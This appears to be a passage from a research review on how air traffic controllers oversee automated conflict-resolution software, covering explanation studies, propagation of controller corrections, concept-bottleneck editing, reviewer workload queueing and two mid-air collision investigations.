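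Researchers at TU Delft and their partners tried to narrow this gap by changing the input to learning systems. In *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) used a picture that controllers can use themselves, the Solution Space Diagram, which shows the headings and speeds available to one aircraft. To draw it, the software works out which velocities relative to another aircraft would lead to a conflict, shifts that zone by the other aircraft's velocity, and cuts off speeds the controlled aircraft cannot fly. Any remaining point outside the shaded conflict zones is a safe combination of speed and heading.

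The systems received this diagram as a 128-by-64-pixel image. One learned to imitate controllers' past solutions, while another trained first on examples from a conventional conflict-solving program and then by reinforcement learning. Both output a heading change.

A controller can see from the shared diagram what information the system had. If a zone is missing, the controller and the system can both be wrong because of the same visible omission. The diagram does not show how the network used the pixels, and two networks could give different advice from the same diagram.

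The diagram also leaves out altitude, even though Nunes and colleagues describe level changes as the most common way to resolve conflicts en route. A system that uses only this diagram cannot propose stopping Northair 52 at flight level 340. The diagram also doesn't show when the aircraft should turn back towards its destination.

### MAHALO: proposals in the controller's own style

The diagram became part of the European project MAHALO, which studied whether software should solve conflicts the way a controller would or explain why it solves them differently. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part, and the analysis covers 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

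Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled the routine traffic and proposed a change of heading for one conflict in each run. There were 18 runs, made up of two conflicts, three kinds of proposal and three levels of explanation:

- **Kind of proposal:** modelled on the controller's own solutions, modelled on those of the group, or optimised without regard to either.
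- **Level of explanation:** a line showing the new heading, the line with the Solution Space Diagram, or both with a text that included the separation the software was aiming for.

The controllers could accept a proposal or change it, and in Sweden they could also reject it. The simulator then paused while they rated how much they agreed with the proposal, how well they understood it and how closely it resembled their own solution. The researchers also measured workload, response time and how much each controller changed the planned separation.

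The kind of proposal had a large effect on agreement in three of the four cases, but not in a consistent direction:

| Trial and conflict | Separation the optimised proposal aimed for | Ratings of agreement | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | 6.6 miles | Optimised above personal and group | 0.34 |
| Italy, second | 7.7 miles | No overall difference | Not significant |
| Sweden, first | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group | 0.53 |
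| Sweden, second | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised | 0.61 |

The effect size is partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in ratings explained by the kind of proposal, after removing the variation due to other factors in the experiment. Westin and colleagues do not state these values, but they can be calculated from the published F statistics.

In the first Italian conflict, controllers altered the optimised proposals by an average of 0.54 miles and the supposedly personal ones by 1.62 miles. In the first Swedish conflict, they altered the optimised proposals more, by an average of 2.02 miles compared with 0.70 miles for the personal ones.

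One reason is that the personal proposals were only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each controller, so they built the proposals from patterns in six attempts at each conflict. Most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. The optimised proposals also differed between the countries. In Italy they came early, with a small turn and a tight margin, and in Sweden they came later and kept the aircraft more than 10 miles apart.

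More explanation had no overall effect on how controllers responded. In the second Italian conflict, it raised agreement with the group's proposals and lowered agreement with the other two kinds. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanation showed controllers the software's target separation, which made it easier for them to notice when they would have chosen a different one.

To examine this, the researchers compared controllers whose usual margins were close to the optimised one with those whose margins were further from it. In the second Italian conflict, when given the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer group left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group altered it by 2.57 miles. That fits the suggestion well, but the groups had only seven or nine people each. The design also allows 84 such comparisons, and the researchers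 found 11 significant differences where they could expect about four by chance alone.

If the suggestion is right, explanations were useful in MAHALO even where they lowered agreement, because they let controllers see a difference that mattered to them. But that difference was one of preference. The paper describes no deliberately unsafe proposals, so we cannot tell from the controllers' changes whether they would have caught one.

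Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) draw a bolder conclusion in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, design guidelines based on the project. They see the greatest benefit in personalised proposals with little explanation, and write that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required." But reviewers are needed because nobody can be certain that the system is doing the right thing. Software that imitates a controller may also repeat that controller's mistakes, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that a proposal is sound.

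Their more practical advice is to give the most explanation when the controller and the software disagree, and to let the controller choose how much to see. When time is short, they think it is enough to show the separation the proposal would produce. They also recommend letting controllers nudge, change or reject a proposal, even if the result is slightly less efficient, because the controller bears the responsibility.

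### ARTIMATION: three displays of the same solution

A second European project, ARTIMATION, used one method of finding solutions and varied only the display. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested the displays with 11 experienced controllers, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to finish their training. A genetic algorithm produced the solutions. It creates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and combines or alters them over many rounds. It ranked solutions higher if they had little time in conflict, short paths and few instructions.

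The first display, called the black box, showed the chosen paths, the instructions in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The second, a heat map, added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts. The third, a storyboard, showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the last moment the controller could act.

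Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, then had to study the solution for at least 30 seconds and at most a minute. Afterward, they drew the solution they would use and answered questions.

The participants understood the black box better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either alternative. Experienced controllers rated their understanding of how the software had reached its solution at 4.0 out of 5 with the black box, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, though the differences within that group were not significant. In the interviews, all 11 of them preferred the black box. Six students chose the black box for future use, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard.

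The black box display gave the action, the order of the instructions and the resulting separation, which are much of what a controller needs to check a proposal. The other displays mainly added evidence of the algorithm's search. A controller may reasonably want the first kind of information and have no time for the second, so the usual summary of this result, that controllers prefer no explanation, can be misleading.

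Several students liked being able to use the heat map to find their own route through the green areas, and it could help a controller allow for bad weather that the algorithm did not account for. Participants also warned that the heat map covered other information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard could distract a controller from the rest of the sector.

Experienced controllers usually compared the software's proposal with their own solution and initially assumed theirs was better. Students were more likely to doubt themselves when the two differed. Most participants thought the software would be of little use in conflicts between two aircraft but more useful when three or more were involved. They also expected to accept proposals more readily when busy, which is when a wrong one would be hardest to notice.

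Familiarity may explain part of the preference, because the black box resembled the tools that controllers already use. The experiment also left out the rest of a controller's work. Hurter and colleagues report ratings, interviews and measurements of brain activity, but not whether one display led participants to draw safer solutions than another.

### Whether controllers need explanations

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries, each lasting between two and three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which software proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's flight level. They then considered 11 reasons for wanting an explanation.

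All eight wanted an explanation for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one for justifying the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted to know why the software had treated two similar conflicts differently, or wanted to learn from it. Only half clearly wanted an explanation for resolving a disagreement with the software. Seven said they didn't need one when the proposal matched their own judgement.

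The controllers ranked the two purposes with the most support among the least important, because they do not affect live traffic. Safety had the highest typical rank. The differences between the rankings were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people.

One controller suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a written explanation or highlight the aircraft concerned. Another wanted an easy way to see what would happen if they accepted the proposal. Fennedy and colleagues argue that explanations should be contrastive, giving the reason the software chose one action over another, especially over the one the controller had in mind. In the example, "340 keeps Northair 52 below Coastline 318, a right turn conflicts with Redwing 7" would be enough. They blame earlier disappointments partly on researchers who designed explanations before finding out what controllers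 wanted to know. They may be right, but the interviews recorded what controllers say they want and did not test how well they perform.

Three views of explanations remain in dispute. The most hopeful is that they help people detect errors. In the recommender experiments, which were outside air traffic control, information about the situation helped people work out when and how an imperfect system went wrong. MAHALO's results on separation margins also suggest this, although no one in MAHALO was looking for errors.

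A fluent explanation can accompany a bad proposal as easily as a good one, so explanations might persuade controllers without helping them judge. The controller trials give this concern little support so far. In MAHALO, explanations did not generally increase agreement, and in ARTIMATION, controllers found the barest display most acceptable. But neither trial tested a convincing explanation of a wrong proposal, which would settle the question.

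The third view comes from *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on both European projects and recommends keeping explanations for tasks without time pressure. In the illustrative calculation for a single conflict, the controller had 40 seconds to judge the proposal and a margin of 20, so studying an ARTIMATION display for the full minute would use up both. Training and reviews after a shift are obvious places for explanations, but this leaves open how a controller should recognise a bad proposal during the shift.

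Acceptance rates don't show whether controllers catch the software's errors. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, 5 of them wrong, and two controllers each accept 95. One rejects the 5 wrong proposals, while the other accepts them and rejects 5 good ones for reasons of style. Researchers can tell these controllers apart only if they know which proposals are wrong, as they do in experiments on automation bias.

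A "Why?" button has a related weakness, because a controller will press it only when something already looks odd. Suppose the recorded clearance for Redwing 7 is wrong, and the controller who gave the real one has gone off shift. The software therefore predicts a descent, and the controller now on duty expects one too, so the proposal looks sensible and nobody asks for an explanation. A display that always shows the cleared level used in the prediction, next to the level the crew has selected, would give the controller a chance to notice the discrepancy.

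## What happens after a person makes a correction

When a controller corrects a wrong level in a label, the correction has to reach every result that depends on it while the aircraft still has time to respond. If the other components kept using the old level, the label would look right, but the predicted path, the list of conflicts and the proposals would still be wrong.

### A wrong level that hides a conflict

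In an invented example, Harbour 61 is climbing through flight level 270 at 1,200 feet a minute when the controller clears it to 330. Because of a speech recognition error, the system records 310. Pinewood 84 is flying level at 320 on a crossing track.

Because of the wrong record, the path predictor shows Harbour 61 levelling off at 310, 1,000 feet below Pinewood 84, and the list of conflicts stays empty. Harbour 61 will actually climb through 320 four minutes and ten seconds after the clearance, 2 miles from Pinewood 84. The two will lose separation about 25 seconds before that. The screen also shows a proposal to descend a third aircraft, Ridgeline 15, to 330, which looks free.

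After one minute the controller notices the error and changes 310 to 330. The software should then:

1. Mark 330 as set by a person, and store who changed it, when, and the old value.
2. Withdraw the proposal for Ridgeline 15, because it assumed that 330 was free.
3. Recalculate Harbour 61's path up to 330.
4. Compare that path with all the traffic in the sector, which reveals the conflict with Pinewood 84 and might reveal others. The Mallard planner from Kent and colleagues does the same after each change of plan.
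5. Propose a solution, such as stopping Harbour 61's climb at 310, and test it against the other traffic.
6. Show the controller what changed: a new conflict, a withdrawn proposal and a new one.

The software withdraws the outdated proposal before recalculating so that the controller can't accept it in the meantime. To do this, the software must store each result with the values used to calculate it. It can then also block the controller from accepting a proposal if one of those values has changed. If Ridgeline 15 already has its clearance to 330, it is too late to withdraw the proposal, and the controller has to give the crew a new level.

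The new proposal happens to be the level the system recorded by mistake. If the controller accepts it, the label will go from 310 to 330 and back to 310 within a couple of minutes, and a colleague might assume someone has undone the correction. A short history beside the label would show that the first 310 was an error and the second is a clearance.

Correcting the error after one minute leaves two minutes and 20 seconds before Harbour 61 passes 310. If the controller notices the error only after three minutes, there are 20 seconds left, less than the 30 seconds allowed earlier for a radio exchange. The correction is still right, but the software should no longer propose stopping at 310. The controller needs to call the crew at once and fix the record afterwards. A short-term conflict alert that relies on the recorded level could also be late.

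### The same error in reverse

Suppose the controller clears Harbour 61 to 310 but the system records 330. The software predicts a conflict with Pinewood 84 that will not happen. It treats 330 as the level Harbour 61 has to reach, so it proposes a 20-degree turn instead of a lower level. If the controller accepts, Harbour 61 flies away from its route for two minutes and back towards it for another two. This adds about 2 nautical miles, or 15 seconds, and two radio calls. This does little harm unless the turn takes the aircraft close to other traffic.

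If the controller corrects the level before the crew begins to turn, the conflict and the proposal both disappear. If the turn has already begun, the software has to start from the new heading and check the way back to the route for conflicts.

This correction is riskier than changing 310 to 330 because it removes a warning. A controller who said "three three zero" but remembers saying "three one zero" would hide a real conflict. The software could compare the new value with the level the crew has selected and keep the conflict on the list until they match.

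### How long a correction lasts and who can overrule it

The rules below are one possible set. They are a designer's judgements and do not come from a trial with controllers.

| What the controller corrected | How long the correction holds | What reopens the question sooner |
|---|---|---|
| A cleared level, heading or speed | Until the controller gives that aircraft a new clearance of the same type | The crew selects a different value |
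| An expected path, such as a slower climb | A minute or two, or until the aircraft levels off | The measured climb differs from the corrected one |
| A listed conflict that the controller dismissed | As long as both aircraft keep to the paths the controller judged | Either aircraft gets a new clearance or leaves its path |
| A proposal that the controller rejected | As long as the conflict stays the same | New traffic rules out the alternatives |

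If a controller corrects a cleared level from 310 to 330, the correction should stand even if the recogniser processes the same recording again and produces 310, because the level was set in a past radio call and the recogniser has no new evidence about it. A corrected climb rate should expire, because it is a forecast, and after a minute of radar data the software may have better information than the controller had. Without an expiry, the corrected rate would eventually be wrong but would still carry extra authority because a person entered it.

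When a correction expires, the software needs to interrupt the controller only if the change adds or removes a conflict. A controller taking over the sector should be able to see which values a colleague set by hand.

Where two controllers share a sector, as at Maastricht, the one who talks to the pilots could have the final say on clearances, and the coordinating controller on levels agreed with neighbouring sectors. The simplest rule, keeping the latest entry, would let one controller erase the other's correction without either noticing. It would be safer for the software to show both values and ask which to keep.

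The controller's record and the crew's selected level can also disagree, and the software should not automatically prefer either. The record shows what the controller intended, while the selected level is better evidence of what the aircraft will do. Until someone has asked the pilot, the software can calculate a path for each value and list a conflict if either path produces one. This will cause some false warnings, but the disagreement makes it obvious what to ask the crew.

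### Language models with a corrected history

An experiment with language models provides evidence from air traffic control that correcting an earlier result improves later ones. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller in a conversation with the pilot of a light aircraft touring the San Francisco Bay Area. The pilot's 36 turns came from a real flight. In half the runs, each model saw its own earlier replies. In the other half, it saw the real controllers' replies instead.

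They also varied the instructions, from a simple statement of the role to a long list of rules and restrictions. The table gives the average ROUGE-L scores when the models also had a transcript of a different flight as an example. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and rises as two texts share more words in the same order.

| Instructions | With the model's own replies | With the true replies |
|---|---|---|
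| Role only | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Local details added | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| Priorities added | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| Strict rules added | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| More examples and restrictions added | 0.159 | 0.224 |

Under the most restrictive instructions, all nine models came closer to the real controllers when they saw the true history instead of their own earlier replies. With their own replies in the history, they tended to repeat "Roger", even when the pilot needed a new frequency, because each "Roger" made the next one more likely. The true history broke this pattern. Correction helped mainly where one error led to the next, and across all five sets of instructions the average gain was only 0.010, which was not statistically significant.

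Because the true history contained wind and air pressure readings, the models also began to offer such readings themselves, with invented values. Another language model scored them on avoiding invented information, and their score fell from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5. A correct intervention can therefore cause new errors later, which is another reason to check the results.

These scores measure similarity to a human transcript, not whether aircraft stayed apart. The pilot's lines were fixed, so a bad instruction had no consequences. The researchers also replaced every reply immediately and without mistakes, whereas a controller would correct a few entries, some of them late.

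### Editing the named values inside a network

Research on image recognition offers more direct evidence about single corrections. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built neural networks that work in two steps. Given a knee X-ray, the first part of the network estimates ten named features, or concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part uses only those values to grade the arthritis:

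concepts = g(image)

grade = f(concepts)

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change that value, and f recalculates the grade. Replacing two of the ten values with the true ones reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. These corrections came from the data set's labels, so the experiment shows the effect of accurate edits but not how well people would make them.

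The effect of corrections depended on how the researchers trained the two parts. When the second part, f, learned from true concept values, the model did best if all ten values were corrected, though without corrections it did slightly worse than other versions. When the researchers trained both parts together and gave heavy priority to the final grade, putting in the true values slightly increased the error. The values inside that network no longer matched their names well, so f had not learned to use true values.

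Engineers face a similar choice with the path predictor. If they train it on the recogniser's output, which sometimes contains the wrong level, it may learn to give the recorded level little weight, and a controller's correction would then have little effect. Training it on verified clearances should make it respond better to corrections, but may make its predictions less accurate when nobody corrects anything.

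Even accurate edits can make a right answer wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an experiment that strengthened a model's values for the features labelled as present in each picture. On a set of bird photographs, this fixed 61 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled 10 per cent of the right ones. The model was right about three-quarters of the time before the edits, so they fixed roughly 143 answers and spoiled 76 per 1,000 pictures. On a larger set of everyday images, the edits fixed 41 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled less than 3 per cent of the right ones.

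Correcting one value may leave related values wrong. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes this as a weakness of earlier models and proposes one that updates correlated concepts after an edit. For example, a misheard callsign might put Harbour 61's new level on Ridgeline 15's label. If the controller only fills in Harbour 61's missing level, Ridgeline 15's label stays wrong. Correcting the callsign should move the clearance to Harbour 61 and restore Ridgeline 15's previous level. A written rule can make both changes without machine learning.

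### When a later component ignores the correction

Some networks have a side channel that lets the second part use the original image as well as the named concepts. This can improve accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, but Koh and colleagues warned that it prevents a clean edit. The network may still respond to the bone spur in the image after the radiologist removes it from the list.

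Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that this problem grows when the input differs from the training data. Networks that let extra information through were less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even after every concept had been corrected. With the same corrections, simple concept bottleneck models were equally accurate on both. To counter the problem, the researchers multiply the extra information by 1 − *H*, where *H* is the network's uncertainty about a concept, from 0 to 1, so that the extra information counts for less when the network is less certain.

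A path predictor could have the same fault if engineers gave it the radio audio as well as the recorded clearance. Suppose static makes "three three zero" sound like "three one zero". The controller changes the record to 330, but the audio still sounds like 310, so the predicted path may not change. The audio would therefore weaken corrections on noisy calls, where controllers probably need them most.

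Engineers can test for this fault by changing a recorded level in a test case and checking that the path, the conflicts and the proposals all change correctly. They should also try wrong values, because a chain that passes on the controller's corrections will pass on the controller's mistakes too. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models that responded more strongly to correct edits also lost more accuracy when the edits were wrong.

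### What people do when they can edit

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Seven of them made 93 edits to the named features the model used, and 14 of these edits changed its diagnosis. The edits often made the features more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answer, apparently because the model weighted the features differently than the clinicians would have.

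Just under half of the edits looked like experiments, in which a clinician moved a value partway or changed it several times. In a second study, where non-experts played blackjack with a model's advice, about two-thirds of the edits looked like experiments. Controllers may also want to try a different level to see what the software predicts. They need a separate mode for this, because the chain would otherwise treat a trial value as a real clearance and might withdraw a sound proposal.

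*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger studies with 705 participants in all. In one, participants had to identify fraudulent emails using features such as "time pressure", and in the other they had to tell two species of sparrow apart by their markings. Participants saw a prediction that was right 80 per cent of the time, and some could edit the features behind it.

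| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who could edit but never did | 36% | 35% |
| Wrong values they edited | 22% | 33% |
| Right values they edited | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items without an edit | 83% | 79% |
| Accuracy on items with an edit | 82% | 88% |

Editing was associated with better results only for the sparrows, where the features were easier to judge and the task was less familiar. Participants chose when to edit, so part of that difference may be due to the pictures or the participants rather than the editing. Overall, participants who could edit were no more accurate than those who could only see the features.

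People were more likely to edit a wrong value than a right one, but there are usually far more right values. If 100 of 1,000 values were wrong, people editing at the sparrow rates would change 33 wrong values and 45 right ones. At the email rates, they would change 22 wrong values and 81 right ones. Some of these edits were probably experiments, but software should still compare a correction with other evidence where it can, because many edits may be to values that were already right.

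A cleared level is more like a sparrow's markings than an email's tone because it has a definite value, which the controller recently spoke. That is a reason to expect better corrections from controllers. However, unlike controllers, the participants had no aircraft to attend to while they decided.

The software could also choose which values to ask about. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) trained models to hand a decision to a person only when the person was more likely than the model to be right, with an adjustable penalty for asking. For one bird photograph, the model asked about five of 112 features. When the simulated experts could misjudge features, though, asking about features did not improve the final answers.

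For the example chain, this approach would probably mean asking controllers about the clearances they gave and rarely about climb rates. To train it, engineers would need data on how often controllers are wrong about each, including when they are busy.

### Learning from corrections

A system can also use past corrections to avoid repeating an error. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that stores known mistakes and their human corrections. When a new case resembles a stored one, the model can flag a likely error or apply the old correction automatically. Flagging is safer for recorded clearances, because automatic reuse would copy a controller's mistaken correction to other aircraft.

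Retraining can spread mistakes when developers misread what a correction means. Suppose a controller means to say 310 but says "three three zero", then correctly changes the record to 310. If developers use that record as a transcript of the call, they teach the speech recogniser to hear "three one zero" in a recording of "three three zero". The log should therefore record why someone changed a value, for instance because the software misheard it, the controller misspoke or the plan changed.

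Uncorrected errors are a larger problem. A rough minimum estimated from the Vienna trials is that controllers catch 39 of every 100 errors. At that rate, if developers treat all other entries as right, the remaining 61 errors will be labelled as correct in the training data. They will include many of the errors that are hardest to see, such as a level on the wrong aircraft's label. Retraining could then reduce the mistakes that controllers already catch and leave the others in place, or even reinforce them.

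To avoid this, developers can have other people transcribe a random sample of calls, including calls that nobody corrected. They should set part of that sample aside and test each retrained version on it before the version goes into a control room.

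## Working out how much one reviewer can check

Every inspection point gives a controller more to check each hour. Before building anything, a designer can estimate the total checking time per hour by multiplying the number of aircraft that pass through in an hour, the number of items to review per aircraft, and the number of seconds each check takes.

### A first estimate of the load

Suppose 90 aircraft cross a sector in an hour. If each stays for ten minutes, about 15 are there at any time. The system shows the controller four items for each aircraft, such as recorded clearances and listed conflicts, and a check takes 6 seconds on average:

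90 aircraft × 4 items × 6 seconds = 2,160 seconds

That is 36 minutes, or 60 per cent of the hour. Five items for each aircraft would take 75 per cent, and six would take 90 per cent. All these figures are illustrative.

Even six items seem to leave six minutes to spare. But items arrive irregularly, and when several arrive together, all but one have to wait. The simplest model of such a queue gives:

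average wait = checking time × load ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of the reviewer's time that the checks take. At 60 per cent load, the average wait is 6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 9 seconds. The wait rises steeply near full load because the reviewer has little spare time to clear a backlog.

The same model gives the share of items that wait longer than a time *t*, where *e* is about 2.718:

share = load × *e*^(−(1 − load) × *t* ÷ checking time)

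| Items for each aircraft | Load | Average wait | Waits over 1 minute | Waits over 140 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 9 seconds | 4 an hour | 1 every 52 hours |
| 5 | 75% | 18 seconds | 28 an hour | 1 an hour |
| 6 | 90% | 54 seconds | 179 an hour | 47 an hour |

The last column shows waits longer than 140 seconds, the time left in the earlier budget for one conflict. A proposal that waits longer reaches the controller too late. Between four and six items, the average wait grows sixfold, but the number of waits over 140 seconds grows more than two-thousandfold. A designer who looked only at the 54-second average for six items might conclude that the load was just about manageable.

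Most late checks would do no harm, because most recorded clearances involve no conflict. The software could therefore sort the queue by urgency. If all kinds of item take equally long to check, sorting doesn't shorten the average wait, but it makes the least urgent items wait longest.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that items arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that one reviewer checks them in order and does nothing else. It also assumes that checking times vary in a particular way, with many short checks and a few long ones.

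Average waits depend on how much checking times vary, even when the average checking time stays the same. If every check took exactly 6 seconds, the average waits would halve, to 4.5, 9 and 27 seconds. If 17 of every 18 checks took 4 seconds and the other took 40, about as long as judging a proposal, the average check would still take 6 seconds, but the average waits would rise to 13, 26 and 78 seconds.

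Traffic also bunches, so the estimate should use the busiest half-hour or a shorter peak period. If 60 of the 90 aircraft arrive in the first half-hour and each generates four items, the reviewer's load in that half-hour is 80 per cent and items wait about 24 seconds on average.

The biggest omission is the controller's other work. Suppose radio calls and coordination with other sectors take 18 minutes of the hour, or 30 per cent. Checking four items for each aircraft then brings the total load to 90 per cent. If the calls also average 6 seconds and always take priority over checks, a check waits about 77 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds without the calls. Checking five items brings the load to 105 per cent, and the backlog grows by three minutes of work every hour.

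The designer can also work backwards from a limit on total load. If the load should stay below 70 per cent and radio and coordination take 30, 24 minutes of each hour are left for checks. At 6 seconds each, that is 240 checks, or fewer than three for each aircraft. The designer chooses the 70 per cent limit and should test it in a simulation.

Time saved on other tasks can be used for some of the checks. In the Vienna trials, speech recognition removed manual entries that had taken about a quarter of the controllers' time. That time would be enough for nearly 150 six-second checks an hour. The gain would be smaller in daily work, where controllers make fewer manual entries.

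Real controllers will probably check faster and less carefully, or skip items, rather than let a queue grow for an hour. The screen may therefore look up to date when the load is far too high. If a forecast shows long waits, skipped checks are likely too.

### Measuring how hard a controller is working

Two controllers who are each busy for 50 minutes of an hour can experience very different workloads. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main ways of measuring the difference.

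The most direct way to measure workload is to ask people to rate it. In simulations, retired controllers rated theirs from 1 (low) to 7 (high). A rating can reflect difficulty that a count of aircraft misses, but giving one interrupts the work, and two people may rate the same workload differently.

Estimating workload from traffic data avoids the interruption. The number of aircraft is generally the strongest influence on workload, but the distances between them and their changes of heading, speed and level also matter. Even a few aircraft can overload a controller if they interact in a complicated way. These measures tend to change together, so researchers struggle to tell how much each contributes. Controllers also change their methods as traffic increases, so workload doesn't rise in a straight line with the number of aircraft.

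Researchers have also measured eye movements, heart rate and the brain's electrical activity. Body-worn sensors can disturb the controller, and cameras raise privacy concerns. Pang and colleagues think it very unlikely that control rooms will soon collect such data in real time.

We know much less about how well any of these measures predicts errors. The prediction studies in the review mostly test how well workload itself can be predicted, often using ratings as the correct answer. Even a model that predicted every rating perfectly might not help us estimate how many wrong flight levels the controller would miss.

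Detection times are closer to what a designer needs. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a collision near Washington, cites a study of expert tower controllers whose average time to detect an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. With a range that wide, the average for all events would be a poor guide to how soon a controller will notice a particular error.

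### Forecasting workload

A workload forecast would let a supervisor add staff before a controller is in difficulty. Pang and colleagues tried to predict the next workload rating from recorded traffic. Retired controllers handled simulated approaches to Phoenix in three 25-minute scenarios: one with ordinary traffic, one with heavier traffic, and one with heavy traffic plus problems such as a runway change or communication errors.

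The model represents the traffic at each moment as a graph, a network of linked points that each stand for an aircraft. A neural network processes several of these graphs in sequence, so it can learn from changes in the traffic. The model predicted ratings more accurately than models that used hand-designed measures of complexity. Adding information about how close aircraft came to one another also made predictions more accurate than using traffic density alone.

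The researchers then used conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of likely answers, such as "4 or 5", instead of a single one. The set includes the right rating more often than a single guess is correct, partly because it covers more ratings. A supervisor could act on "6 or 7" but would learn little from "3, 4, 5 or 6".

Three short scenarios at one location are too few to show that the model would work elsewhere. A model trained on present-day control would also not account for the review queue. If a system adds four checks for each aircraft, the designer needs to add the number and age of unchecked items to the model's inputs and collect new ratings.

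### Simulations with traffic above current levels

*Toward Automated Air Traffic Control* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2012) describes three of NASA's simulation studies in which controllers worked with software that detected and resolved conflicts. Traffic reached about three times what controllers handled at the time. When controllers resolved conflicts by hand, performance fell as traffic rose. The researchers concluded that automation could support the higher traffic levels in a way controllers found acceptable.

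At three times the traffic, or 270 aircraft an hour, checking four items for each aircraft would take 108 minutes every hour. One controller can't do that, so most results have to go through unchecked. Even if a simulation shows that people and software together keep aircraft apart at that traffic level, the people may not have been able to catch the software's mistakes.

### Überlingen, 2002

Before the collision over Überlingen, the controller became overloaded even though traffic was light. He was alone in charge of all the airspace that the Zurich centre controlled at night, according to the German investigators (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). His only colleague on the shift had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years.

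Technicians working on the centre's systems that night had put the radar system into a fallback mode, which removed the visual short-term conflict alert, and the controller did not know it was missing. They had also switched off the main telephone system. Then an Airbus arrived late for Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport, and he had to handle its approach from a second workstation, with a different radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale.

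He tried to call the Friedrichshafen tower, but the backup telephone did not work. He spent longer on this than he had intended, while two aircraft at the same level converged on the other screen. The BFU writes that his workload "increased subtly and continuously" and reduced his awareness of the upper airspace.

The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before the controller told the Tupolev to descend. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, after he had given the instruction, but nobody in the control room heard it.

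The BFU lists two immediate causes. The controller did not notice the developing conflict in time, and the Tupolev crew descended against the instruction from their collision avoidance system. The systemic causes it lists include management's failure to keep every open workstation staffed at night. The BFU discusses overload in its analysis but does not include it in either list.

The controller's workload that night came from the second workstation, the telephone and the missing tools, so an estimate based on the number of aircraft would have shown almost no problem. He thought he could cope and saw no reason to call his colleague back. The BFU adds that anyone in his position would probably have hesitated to wake a resting colleague.

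### Reagan National, 2025

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. One controller was handling both the aeroplanes and the helicopters, a job the tower could divide between two people. NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the controller had between 7 and 12 aircraft during the 20 minutes before the collision.

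He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when traffic reached 10 aircraft. He thought about asking for a second controller but did not, because a helicopter then left the area. About 90 seconds before the collision, traffic rose to 12 aircraft. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots on his frequencies exchanged 29 transmissions, an average of one every four seconds. He communicated with six aircraft in that time and had to keep track of six more.

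The tower had enough staff on duty to split the job. The supervisor, who could have ordered the split, told investigators there had been only one helicopter at a time, but there were five at the peak. He had been supervising for more than two hours, and the NTSB concluded that this had probably made him less alert. An assistant controller was supposed to watch for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the alert sounded.

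The alert first sounded 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart (Soper, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The controller responded about six seconds later. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch and blocked most of that instruction. The NTSB says he should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend.

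The NTSB notes that his question took less mental effort than composing such an alert, and high workload leaves less capacity for unusual situations. An overloaded reviewer may likewise choose the least demanding response, which on a screen of proposed clearances is usually to press the accept button.

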